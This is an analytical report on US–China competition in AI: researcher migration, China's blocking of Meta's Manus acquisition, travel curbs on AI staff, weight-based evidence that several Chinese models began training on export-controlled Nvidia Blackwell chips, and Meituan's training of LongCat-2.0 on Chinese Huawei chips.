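The few who return can still have a large effect. Of the ten in the Carnegie study, two founded start-ups, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and set up Moonshot AI in 2023. Large Chinese companies have also hired senior people directly from American labs. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI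 researcher, its chief AI scientist.

Such people know, for example, which expensive experiments failed at Google or OpenAI and how those companies organise a large training run. A former employer can sue over stolen documents, but it can do little to stop people using their experience. Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent have therefore benefited more from American employers and universities than a count of home-trained staff would suggest, but the United States cannot take that knowledge back, just as it cannot take back published methods.

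American labs need Chinese researchers as well. In the 2019 sample, 27 per cent of the researchers at US institutions had a first degree from China, compared with 31 per cent who had an American one. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute figure of 38 per cent for the Chinese share of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022. China is largely the supplier of researchers and can cut off the United States, as the United States can cut off China's supply of chips.

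### The sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web, writes reports and carries out other tasks with little supervision. It became a test of whether a Chinese team could take its skills to an American owner.

Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025. Two months later the US investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. Butterfly Effect then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and reincorporated in Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes this as a way round US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms. On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta in a deal worth more than $2 billion.

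China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders to Beijing from Singapore, where they lived: Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* adds that they could still travel within China.

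On 27 April the commission announced that it had prohibited foreign investment in the Manus acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the statement was one line long and did not name Meta.

The legal basis was China's measures for reviewing the security of foreign investment, which took effect in 2021. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains how they work. A foreign investor must notify the authorities before it takes control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, including "key technologies" and important internet services. Control can mean owning more than half of the shares or having a material influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. A review can go through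 three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and the last can run longer in special cases. Officials can clear the deal, with or without conditions, or prohibit it, and they can order the parties to undo a deal already carried out.

The deal was formally an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one, but the measures cover indirect investment in China. Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, says Chinese regulators look past a company's legal address to where its technology, staff and data came from. Butterfly Effect had developed most of its technology in China. By this reasoning, closing its Chinese offices and registering elsewhere is not enough for a company to stop being treated as Chinese.

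Zhou suggests four likely motives for the ban: fear of losing controlled technology, fear of losing data, a wish to discourage moves to Singapore to escape review, and reluctance to strengthen a major American competitor. These are a well-informed lawyer's guesses, since the commission published no reasons. They fit the known facts, but nobody outside the government can tell which mattered most, so other founders cannot easily tell what would have made the sale acceptable.

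*The Manus Decision* (2026), by the US law firm Morgan Lewis, calls the decision the first publicly confirmed case in which China used this review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. Chinese commentary played down its reach. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the decision did not ban AI companies from going abroad. That argument has some merit, since selling software to foreign customers or hiring in Singapore is quite different from selling a whole company to Meta. But the distinction will do little to reassure a founder who moves abroad partly in the hope of selling to an American buyer.

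Undoing the deal took months. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that Meta cut Manus off from its data systems in June while the founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back. Early investors, including Tencent, joined the effort. In August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the day of the sale. By the start of September, the founders were in charge again.

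On 8 October the company announced that it had raised more than $500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, names Boyu Capital and IDG Capital as the lead investors, joined by Tencent and two other earlier backers. Manus's annualized revenue had reportedly grown from about $100 million at the time of the sale to about $500 million in June. The company had also considered a joint venture incorporated in China to prepare for a listing in Hong Kong.

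The founders may not have lost money. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) mentions an earlier report that they were seeking a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had agreed to pay. But they lost the choice of who would own the company, and at least for a time, two of them could not go home to Singapore. It is unclear whether Xiao and Ji can now leave China.

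The Manus case is limited evidence about DeepSeek or Moonshot, because Manus coordinates several models to carry out tasks and was not known for training a frontier model of its own. But Beijing would probably guard a frontier lab more closely than Manus, so an American company that wanted DeepSeek's staff could not count on buying DeepSeek.

### Permission to travel

An American company that cannot buy a Chinese lab can still try to hire its engineers. Beijing has been making this harder too, mostly through unpublished instructions.

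In 2025, Chinese authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report. Some engineers also had to report their foreign travel plans. By May 2026, certain people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad, according to anonymous sources in a Bloomberg article that ThePrint republished in full as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). China had long applied such limits to nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state firms, but extending them to private companies was new. Officials reportedly choose individuals by their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer, and nobody outside the government knows how many people are restricted.

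By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of a second Bloomberg report. An engineer is much less likely to take a job in California during a business trip if the family might not be allowed to follow.

A more general Chinese rule took effect on 15 September 2026. Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) explains that citizens who break the rules on importing or exporting technology can be barred from leaving the country if their actions endanger industrial or technological security. Those who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return. This rule applies only to people who have committed a violation, whereas the approval list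 apparently covers anyone officials consider important. Beijing did not need the new rule to hold the Manus founders, whom it had stopped from leaving six months earlier.

The American government also limits movement. Sheehan and Zhuang trace the obstacles to 2018, when the first Trump administration began restricting student visas and discussed banning Chinese students altogether. Applicants faced long delays renewing their visas and could not be sure of finishing their degrees. Prosecutors charged several Chinese researchers in prominent cases, many of which later collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt the US government had racially profiled them. In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

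If Washington's aim is to hold Chinese labs back, these limits are probably counterproductive. Most of the Chinese researchers who came to the United States in earlier years stayed, and 41 of the 87 in the Carnegie study now work for US companies. A student whom the United States turns away is likely to go to a Chinese university or lab instead. Keeping some people out could improve security, since a few returnees can take a great deal of know-how to China. But on the Carnegie figures, Washington would have to turn away nearly nine people who would have stayed for each returnee it stopped.

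DeepSeek would lose hardly any of its current staff if the United States closed its universities and companies to Chinese citizens, so in that sense its workforce is independent of American employers. The engineers themselves are less independent, because one who wanted to take a job in San Francisco might need the Chinese government's permission to leave and a visa from the US government to enter, and either government could refuse.

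Beijing's limits could also cost Chinese labs some of the people they most want. A Google researcher considering a job at ByteDance now has to consider that the move might be hard to reverse, especially after what happened to Xiao and Ji. Bloomberg's report raised a similar problem with younger engineers. Those who hope for an international career have a reason to leave China early, before officials decide they are too important to go.

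## Traces of Nvidia chips in DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek disclosed that it trained V3 on Nvidia's H800 chips. When it released V4 in April 2026, it did not specify whether it had used any Nvidia chips, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. A US official had already accused DeepSeek of using Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which exporters cannot send to China without a licence, but had offered no technical evidence.

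*Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by the nonprofit Unemployment Labs on 12 November 2026, presented such evidence. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit, tried to work out what kind of chip each model was started on, using only the weights that Chinese labs had published.

### How starting numbers can identify a chip

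Before training begins, software gives every weight in a model a random-looking starting value. A formula generates these values from a single number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same values, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly.

A large model has billions of weights, so the chip divides the job of filling them among many parallel workers, called threads. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains how this works in PyTorch, the software DePue examined. Each thread has its own list of numbers, which depends on the seed. The first thread fills the first weight, the second thread fills the second, and so on. When every thread has placed one number, the first thread places its second number in the next empty position.

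The number of threads depends on the chip because, for a large enough job, the software runs 2,048 threads on each processor core (which Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor). A chip with more cores fills more weights before it returns to its first thread. After that point, the same numbers end up in different places on different chips.

| Chip | Cores | Threads | Where the millionth weight comes from |
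|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper H800, H100 SXM and H200 | 132 | 270,336 | Fourth number of thread 188,992 |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | 148 | 303,104 | Fourth number of thread 90,688 |
| Blackwell GB200 and GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | Fourth number of thread 66,112 |

The last column is calculated from the thread counts. On a Hopper chip, three full rounds fill 3 × 270,336 = 811,008 weights, so in the fourth round thread 188,992 fills the millionth weight.

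Other researchers had run into this effect while trying to repeat training runs exactly on different chips. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that when they generated 40,961 random numbers from the same seed, an older chip gave different results from the rest. They solved this by generating long lists in pieces of 40,960 numbers or fewer. A lab could do the same when it initializes a model, and the weights would then contain no sign of the chip's core count.

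Training changes most of the starting values but leaves a few almost intact. A model's vocabulary often includes spare entries that never occur in the training text, so training barely changes their weights. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a case in which 833 untouched weights were enough to identify the seed. Each weight gave 24 equations about the generator's internal state, which had 19,968 unknown bits. The resulting 19,992 equations, with 31 more that hold for any such state, had only one solution. That generator was of a different kind from the one PyTorch uses on Nvidia's chips, and DePue found the seeds by searching instead.

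The other weights still resemble their starting values only faintly, but there are so many of them that the resemblance is detectable. A correlation of 0.01 would be indistinguishable from chance in a hundred weights, but in 25 million, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.0002, so 0.01 would be 50 times the normal variation.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) gives some independent support for the survival of traces. In its experiments, models that started from different seeds still had distinct statistical signatures after training on about 10 billion tokens. But V4-Pro was trained on about 3,300 times as much text, so these experiments don't show how much would survive a full-size run.

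DePue's search covered about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout. For each model, DePue picked the combination that best reproduced the surviving pattern, then tested it without further adjustment on weights left out of the search. This test matters because a search that large will find some combinations that fit by luck, and those should fail on new weights.

### Which models match Blackwell

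Six models from four companies match Blackwell chips. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, a financial technology firm that makes the Ling models.

| Lab | Earlier model that matches Hopper | Models that match Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash, 148 cores, and V4-Pro, 152 cores (April 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and K3.1-Pro (November 2026), both 152 cores |
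| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3, 148 cores (June 2026) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash, 152 cores (October 2026) |

The six models probably come from only five large training runs. K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, and DePue thinks it may be K3 with more post-training.

The traces date from the start of a model's training, so they can lag well behind a lab's chip purchases. DeepSeek made V3.2 by training V3 on about 946 billion more tokens, and V3.2 would look like a Hopper model whichever chips DeepSeek used for the extra training. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, released six weeks before K3, shows signs of a transition between chips. It uses weights from the Hopper period but has a small added part that matches a B200 or B300.

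The newest models DePue could examine from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, the phone maker Xiaomi and the start-up StepFun all have traces that match Nvidia's Hopper chips. These labs may have no Blackwell chips, or they may have used them only to improve older models. DePue can't examine closed models, which include some of Alibaba's largest and most of ByteDance's. LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained on non-Nvidia processors, has no trace of Nvidia chips.

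A Hopper match is weak evidence of whether a lab obtained its chips legally, because the H800, H100 SXM and H200 have the same layout but have been subject to different US rules.

### How far to trust the matches

DePue measures the strength of a match in sigma, the number of standard deviations above what random variation would produce. Among 6 trillion combinations, the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma. The best match is at least 49 sigma in each of the six Blackwell models and reaches 1,385 in one. Even the weakest single test DePue reports reaches 20 sigma, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

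High sigma values cannot rule out a different chip with the same layout, though. The one known candidate is AMD's MI300X, which DePue confirmed produces the same layouts as Blackwell when configured to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. To tell the two apart, DePue used tiny differences in how AMD and Nvidia chips perform one calculation. For V4-Flash, the two makers' chips produce different results for 377 values. The published weights matched Nvidia's result on 363 of them and AMD's on none.

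That test could not show whether the labs used Nvidia or AMD chips for the other five models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely, because a lab would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. Even if DePue were wrong, the labs would still have used a restricted chip, because the United States also restricts exports of AMD's MI300X to China. DePue also reproduced the matches for V4-Flash and Kimi K3 on physical Blackwell chips.

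The best overall check of DePue's method is a set of 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The method gave the right answer for all of them. It matched one, Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra, to a 152-core chip, and Nvidia says it used the GB200 for one phase of training. But the sample is small, and a method that misread one model in ten would still have an 8 per cent chance of getting all 24 right.

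A lab could generate a model's starting weights on one kind of chip, then copy them to another and do all the training there. DePue therefore says that a Blackwell trace is evidence, but not proof, that the model was trained on Blackwell chips. Owen notes that the technology site TechCrunch went further and said the labs had trained the models on the restricted chips. TechCrunch is probably right about most of the training. Among the 24 models, the chip that generated the starting weights matched the hardware the developer named in the cases where it was disclosed. It would also be odd for four Chinese labs to have Blackwell chips and use them only for the first few minutes of work.

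### How many chips V4-Pro needed

DePue estimated the size of each training run from the amount of computation it required. For V4-Pro, that was about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 49 billion active parameters × 33 trillion tokens).

DePue assumes that the chips ran at 35 per cent of their top speed for two to three months. If the top speed of a GB200 is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, each chip does about 8.75 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, the whole run takes about 3.1 million chip-hours, or roughly 2,100 chips running for 60 days or 1,400 for 90 days.

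DePue's best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500 chips, with a range of 750 to 6,000. The range is wide because DeepSeek has not disclosed how long the run took or how efficiently it used the chips. If DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, as it did for V3, it might have needed only about half as many chips. Owen reports that DePue is not confident in these estimates, but the same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek disclosed.

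| Model | Fewest Blackwell chips | DePue's best estimate | Most Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
| V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

If these figures are about right, DeepSeek did three times as much computation for V4-Pro as for V3 with a similar number of chips. Most of the increase would have come from newer chips.

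DeepSeek could still have trained V4-Pro without Blackwell chips, but it would have taken longer. At the speed its H800s reached on V3, training would have taken an estimated 7.9 million chip-hours, or a little over five months on the 2,048 chips that trained V3. Labs release new models every few months, so this would have been a serious delay, and it would have left less time for experiments.

DePue estimates that a Blackwell chip costs roughly $70,000, based on a Wall Street Journal report about 36,000 of them in Malaysia for ByteDance's use. At that price, V4-Pro's cluster would cost $140 million to $175 million, and DePue estimates more than half a billion dollars for the five runs together. These are purchase prices, and a lab that rented its chips would pay much less for a single run. At an illustrative $4 an hour, 3.1 million chip-hours would cost about $12 million.

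### The dispute over V4

The public argument began before V4 existed, when the technology publication The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. According to the summary in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), buyers allegedly installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for equipment companies to inspect the sites, then took the servers apart and shipped them to China. DIGITIMES reported that couriers carried some of the chips across borders in suitcases.

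Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no evidence of "phantom datacenters" of this kind. It said such smuggling seemed "far-fetched" but that it would pursue any tip. DeepSeek did not comment. Nvidia's reply still appears in articles about later accusations, but it came 11 months before DePue's report and was about a particular smuggling scheme, and in it Nvidia did not deny that Chinese labs used Blackwell chips.

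On 23 February 2026, an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, but would not explain how the government got this information or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

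V4 came out two months later, and Huawei presented it as a success for Chinese chips. Huawei said V4-Flash, the smaller model, was partly trained on its processors, and that its Ascend systems could run both models. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek itself said it had used Ascend chips in training.

Huawei's statement and DePue's findings can both be true. DeepSeek could have started training V4-Flash on Blackwell chips and used Ascend chips for a later stage. The "part" of the training that Huawei referred to could also be very small. Post-training took well under 1 per cent of the chip-hours for V3, though DeepSeek probably used many more for V4. Huawei made no such claim about V4-Pro, the larger model.

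Other reports suggest DeepSeek did not yet have enough suitable Huawei chips for a full training run. DIGITIMES says the company had reportedly struggled to train an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips and gone back to Nvidia. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two people who said DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors to expect the first deliveries of Huawei training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest, which was several months after V4's release.

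DePue's evidence makes the official's main claim much more credible but doesn't support the claim about Inner Mongolia. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of its American chips, but if DeepSeek tried, it missed this one. Labs now know about the trace and can avoid leaving it, so a future model without it might still have started on Blackwell.

### Smuggled chips or rented ones

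Whether anyone broke the law depends largely on where the chips are. Nobody has reported a US licence for sending Blackwell chips to China, so a Blackwell cluster in Inner Mongolia would almost certainly mean someone had violated export controls. But a Chinese lab could also use chips abroad over the internet. The investor Stephen Wu, in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), says that a data centre in Malaysia can comply fully with US rules "while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". All six models came out before the US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November.

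The traces are weak evidence of which route each lab used. People with knowledge of the smuggling told The Information that smugglers prefer servers with eight chips, such as those built around the B200, because they are small and easy to move. The traces in V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 match the B200 or B300, while those in V4-Pro and Kimi K3 match the GB200 or GB300. Nvidia's main GB200 system is a large rack with 72 chips, and V4-Pro would have needed about 28 to 35 such racks. These would be much harder to smuggle, so rental abroad seems more likely for V4-Pro and Kimi K3. The labs could also have rented chips for V4-Flash and M3, since many foreign data centres have B200s.

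Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, alleged in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. He cited US intelligence, so outsiders cannot check the location, but the claim is consistent with the trace of Nvidia chips in Kimi K3.

Either route would be hard to police by counting chips. TechCrunch cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. V4-Pro's cluster would be less than 1 per cent of those.

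American policymakers disagree about what to do if Chinese labs depend on such chips. Saif Khan, a former White House official, told Reuters that Chinese AI companies' reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed how few good chips China made, and that approving H200 sales would be "a lifeline". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, argued that selling advanced chips to China would make Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers less eager to catch up.

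DePue's findings favour Khan's view of the present. Four Chinese labs moved from one generation of Nvidia chips to the next, even though a Chinese alternative was on sale. Huang's concern is more about the future, and Liang's reported plan to train on Huawei chips gives it some support. If Huawei can deliver enough of them, DeepSeek will rely less on smuggled chips and foreign data centres, and US export restrictions will constrain it less.

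## Models trained on Chinese chips: LongCat-2.0 and Huawei's Ascend

In mid-June 2026, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models was known to have been pretrained on Chinese chips, although labs widely used such chips to run finished models. Two weeks later, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0 and said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese hardware. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* describes Meituan as a late entrant that launched its first model only at the end of 2025.

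### How Meituan trained LongCat-2.0

LongCat-2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token. The number varies from 33 to 56 billion because the model sends easy tokens, such as punctuation, to "experts" that do no calculation. Meituan pretrained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens, according to its Hugging Face page, *LongCat-2.0*. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, that would take about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion), almost the same as for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

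LongCat-2.0 took far more chip-hours to train than V4-Pro would have on Nvidia chips. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports in *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* that Meituan used more than 50,000 chips for over a month. 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, gives a steady speed of more than 1 trillion tokens a day, at which 35 trillion tokens would take about 35 days. This is consistent with ifeng's report, and together the figures imply about 42 million chip-hours. V4-Pro would have taken an estimated 3.1 million chip-hours on Blackwell chips, or 7.9 million on H800s running as fast as they did for V3.

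On these figures, each of Meituan's chips did about a fifth as much work as one of DeepSeek's H800s. The comparison is rough because it assumes that all 50,000 chips worked on the run throughout, and because DeepSeek sped up V3's training by using 8-bit numbers. Meituan gives the total only as "millions of accelerator-hours", and if the true figure is well below 42 million, each chip did more than a fifth as much. But it seems clear that Meituan made up for slower chips by using many more of them.

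Meituan has not named its supplier, but the evidence strongly suggests it is Huawei. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, notes that Meituan said it used the Huawei Collective Communication Library, software that passes data between Huawei's chips. ifeng says it learned that the cluster consisted of Huawei's Ascend chips. i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion-parameter models onto Chinese chips* describes groups of up to 48 machines joined by fast links, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, built from Ascend 910C chips, also has 48 machines. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's engineering notes, cautions that outsiders have inferred the use of the 910C from the communication library, without official confirmation.

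Some outside evidence also supports the claim that Meituan did without Nvidia. DePue found no trace of Nvidia chips in LongCat-2.0, though a positive match to an Ascend chip would be stronger evidence. Meituan's account is detailed and consistent, and nobody has produced evidence against it.

### How good the model is

In Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0 was close to the American models of early 2026 at programming. It scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult software engineering, against 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 57.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses several programming languages, it scored 77.3 against 77.8 for Opus 4.6. But LongCat-2.0 trailed Gemini and GPT-5.5 on tests of mathematics, science and following instructions, sometimes by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat 2.0 shows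 China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*.

Meituan reported 88.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but the independent testing company Artificial Analysis measured 78.0 per cent, according to LLMBase's *Longcat 2.0*. Different test settings could explain part of the gap. Opper's later listing, *LongCat 2.0*, ranks the model 186th of 633. LongCat-2.0 is therefore good evidence that Chinese chips can support a very large training run, but weaker evidence that they can produce a model as good as the best Chinese ones. The chips may not be the cause of the lower results, since Meituan has less experience than DeepSeek or Alibaba and could have made a weaker model on any hardware.

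On 2 November, Meituan released LongCat-2.5, which is the same size as LongCat-2.0 but also handles images. *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* (秦, 2026) reports that Meituan again used only Chinese chips for training and that the model's scores on several tests fell between those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in May and July. Meituan's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 79.9 to 91.9 in four months. According to ifeng's *美团发布新一代大模型LongCat-2.5* (2026), the new model beat Opus 5 by 51.8 to 50.3 on an office automation test but remained somewhat behind the leading American models at programming and command-line tasks. These comparisons are also Meituan's own, and they left out Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June.

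### Why training is harder to move than running a model

A lab can move a finished model to new chips fairly easily, because running it uses only part of what training requires. Training puts more strain on memory, the links between chips, reliability and software.

Running a model requires memory for its weights and the attention cache. During training, the chips must also store a correction for each weight and the optimizer's records of earlier corrections. In a common set-up, training takes 16 bytes per parameter, or about 26 terabytes for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. That would fill 320 80-gigabyte H800s, before counting any intermediate results. The finished model, at one byte per parameter, would fit on 20. i-SCOOP says that Meituan's chips hold less than the H800, so Meituan had to divide the model among more of them.

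Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, also affects how fast it can train and run models. A chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. Some Chinese chips have far less bandwidth than Nvidia's H800. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* lists 896 gigabytes a second for the K100 from Hygon, another Chinese chipmaker, which is about a quarter of the H800's bandwidth.

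When a model is divided among more chips, they have to exchange more data, and a group that finishes its share of a step often has to wait for results from the others. To speed up this exchange, Huawei joins several hundred chips into a superpod, with links much faster than an ordinary data-centre network. Meituan arranged the work so that most of the traffic stayed inside a superpod. For LongCat-2.5, 秦 reports that such changes raised each chip's speed by 86 per cent over a standard method in one kind of long-text training, which suggests that the standard method wastes much of the chips' capacity.

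Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each chip broke down once every five years on average, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have about one breakdown a day, while 50,000 chips would have about 27. In training, all the chips work on the same model in step, so one failure can stop the whole run. A company running a finished model can send users' requests to other machines if one fails. Meituan wrote software to detect faults, change the number of chips in use and restart automatically, which it says cut the daily failure rate by more than 70 per cent. It also says it never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model because of a fault. Meituan hasn't published the failure rate itself.

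A chip that gives wrong answers without stopping is harder to deal with, because the error can spread through the model unnoticed. Meituan wrote calculation routines that always give the same result for the same input, so if two chips disagree by even one bit, engineers know something is wrong. According to Tabbit, the system also checks for single bits flipped by accident.

Much of this work was necessary because Huawei's software, CANN, is less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. Both include ready-made routines for the calculations that models use most, but Nvidia's have had many more users to find their faults. ifeng reports that Meituan wrote its own versions of several routines, including those for attention and mixture-of-experts layers, and rewrote some basic ones to make them more accurate. A lab using Nvidia chips could usually have used existing routines. According to 杨, Meituan's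 software improvements made training one and a half times as efficient.

A lab has to do most of this work only once. Meituan began in 2023 and needed about three years to reach LongCat-2.0, but LongCat-2.5 followed four months later. Other labs may need less time if Meituan and Huawei share what they learned.

### Other models trained on Chinese chips

Meituan called LongCat-2.0 the first model with over a trillion parameters trained entirely on a Chinese cluster of 50,000 chips. It was probably not the first model of that size trained entirely on Chinese chips. China Telecom's *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE*, published in December 2025, describes models with 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters, all trained from start to finish on Ascend chips. The report deals mainly with engineering, and the models attracted far less attention than LongCat-2.0.

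Claims that a model is "trained on Chinese chips" can mean different things. In the table below, the details for iFlytek, Baidu and RoboBrain come from ifeng.

| Model | Developer | Chips | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 and 2.5 | Meituan | Chinese, almost certainly Ascend | All training |
| TeleChat3-MoE | China Telecom | Ascend | All training |
| Spark | iFlytek | Ascend | Training; stages not listed |
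| Ernie 5.1 | Baidu | Baidu's own Kunlun | Training; stages not listed |
| RoboBrain 2.5 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Moore Threads MTT S5000 | All training, but only 8 billion parameters |
| JuZhou 1.0 | Developers working with the computer maker Sugon | 224 Hygon K100s | Training of an image generator |
| V4-Flash | DeepSeek | Nvidia at the start; Ascend for some training, according to Huawei | Part of training |

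iFlytek's experience shows how much help a lab can need. Huawei sent several hundred people to work on the project in 2023, and at the busiest time more than a thousand engineers were working at iFlytek's headquarters in Hefei. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) also describes substantial software work with the supplier's engineers, although its cluster had less than half of 1 per cent as many chips as Meituan's. Huawei could not give every Chinese lab that much attention.

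Post-training a model on Chinese chips is easier than pretraining one. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a test that adjusted all the weights of V4-Flash, a model DeepSeek had already pretrained, on 128 Ascend 910C chips. The run completed 800 steps with no failed steps or invalid numbers. Each step used 128 examples of up to 8,192 tokens, so the model processed at most 0.84 billion tokens in total, about one forty-thousandth of the text in LongCat-2.0's pretraining. The test shows that Ascend chips can adapt a large model reliably, but most of the problems Meituan had to solve arise only at a much larger scale.

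### Running V4 on Ascend

DeepSeek has relied on Huawei mainly to run V4. Shen reports that, for V4-Pro, DeepSeek used Chinese chips only for inference. DeepSeek's V4 paper says the company used both Nvidia and Ascend chips to test its method of moving data between experts while the chips calculate.

When DeepSeek released V4-Pro, it said that a shortage of high-end computing power limited how many requests it could serve, and that it expected to cut the price sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 superpods became widely available in the second half of the year. This is an unusually direct statement of dependence on a Chinese supplier. The model could run on Ascend, but DeepSeek could not yet get enough of the chips.

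ifeng suggests why Meituan moved its training to Chinese chips before DeepSeek did. DeepSeek wanted the best model as soon as possible and already had years of experience with Nvidia's software. Meituan cared more about a secure supply and was one of the largest internet companies buying Ascend chips. It could also afford to be slower, because it earns its money elsewhere. Its chief executive, Wang Xing, told investors in August that Meituan's models would support its main business and that the company would not become a "token factory". Companies that live by selling access to their models have less freedom to wait.

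### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei's main problem is making enough chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. A cluster of 50,000 would take about a twelfth of that output. Huawei could supply several projects as large as LongCat-2.0, but the same chips also have to run models for the whole Chinese market.

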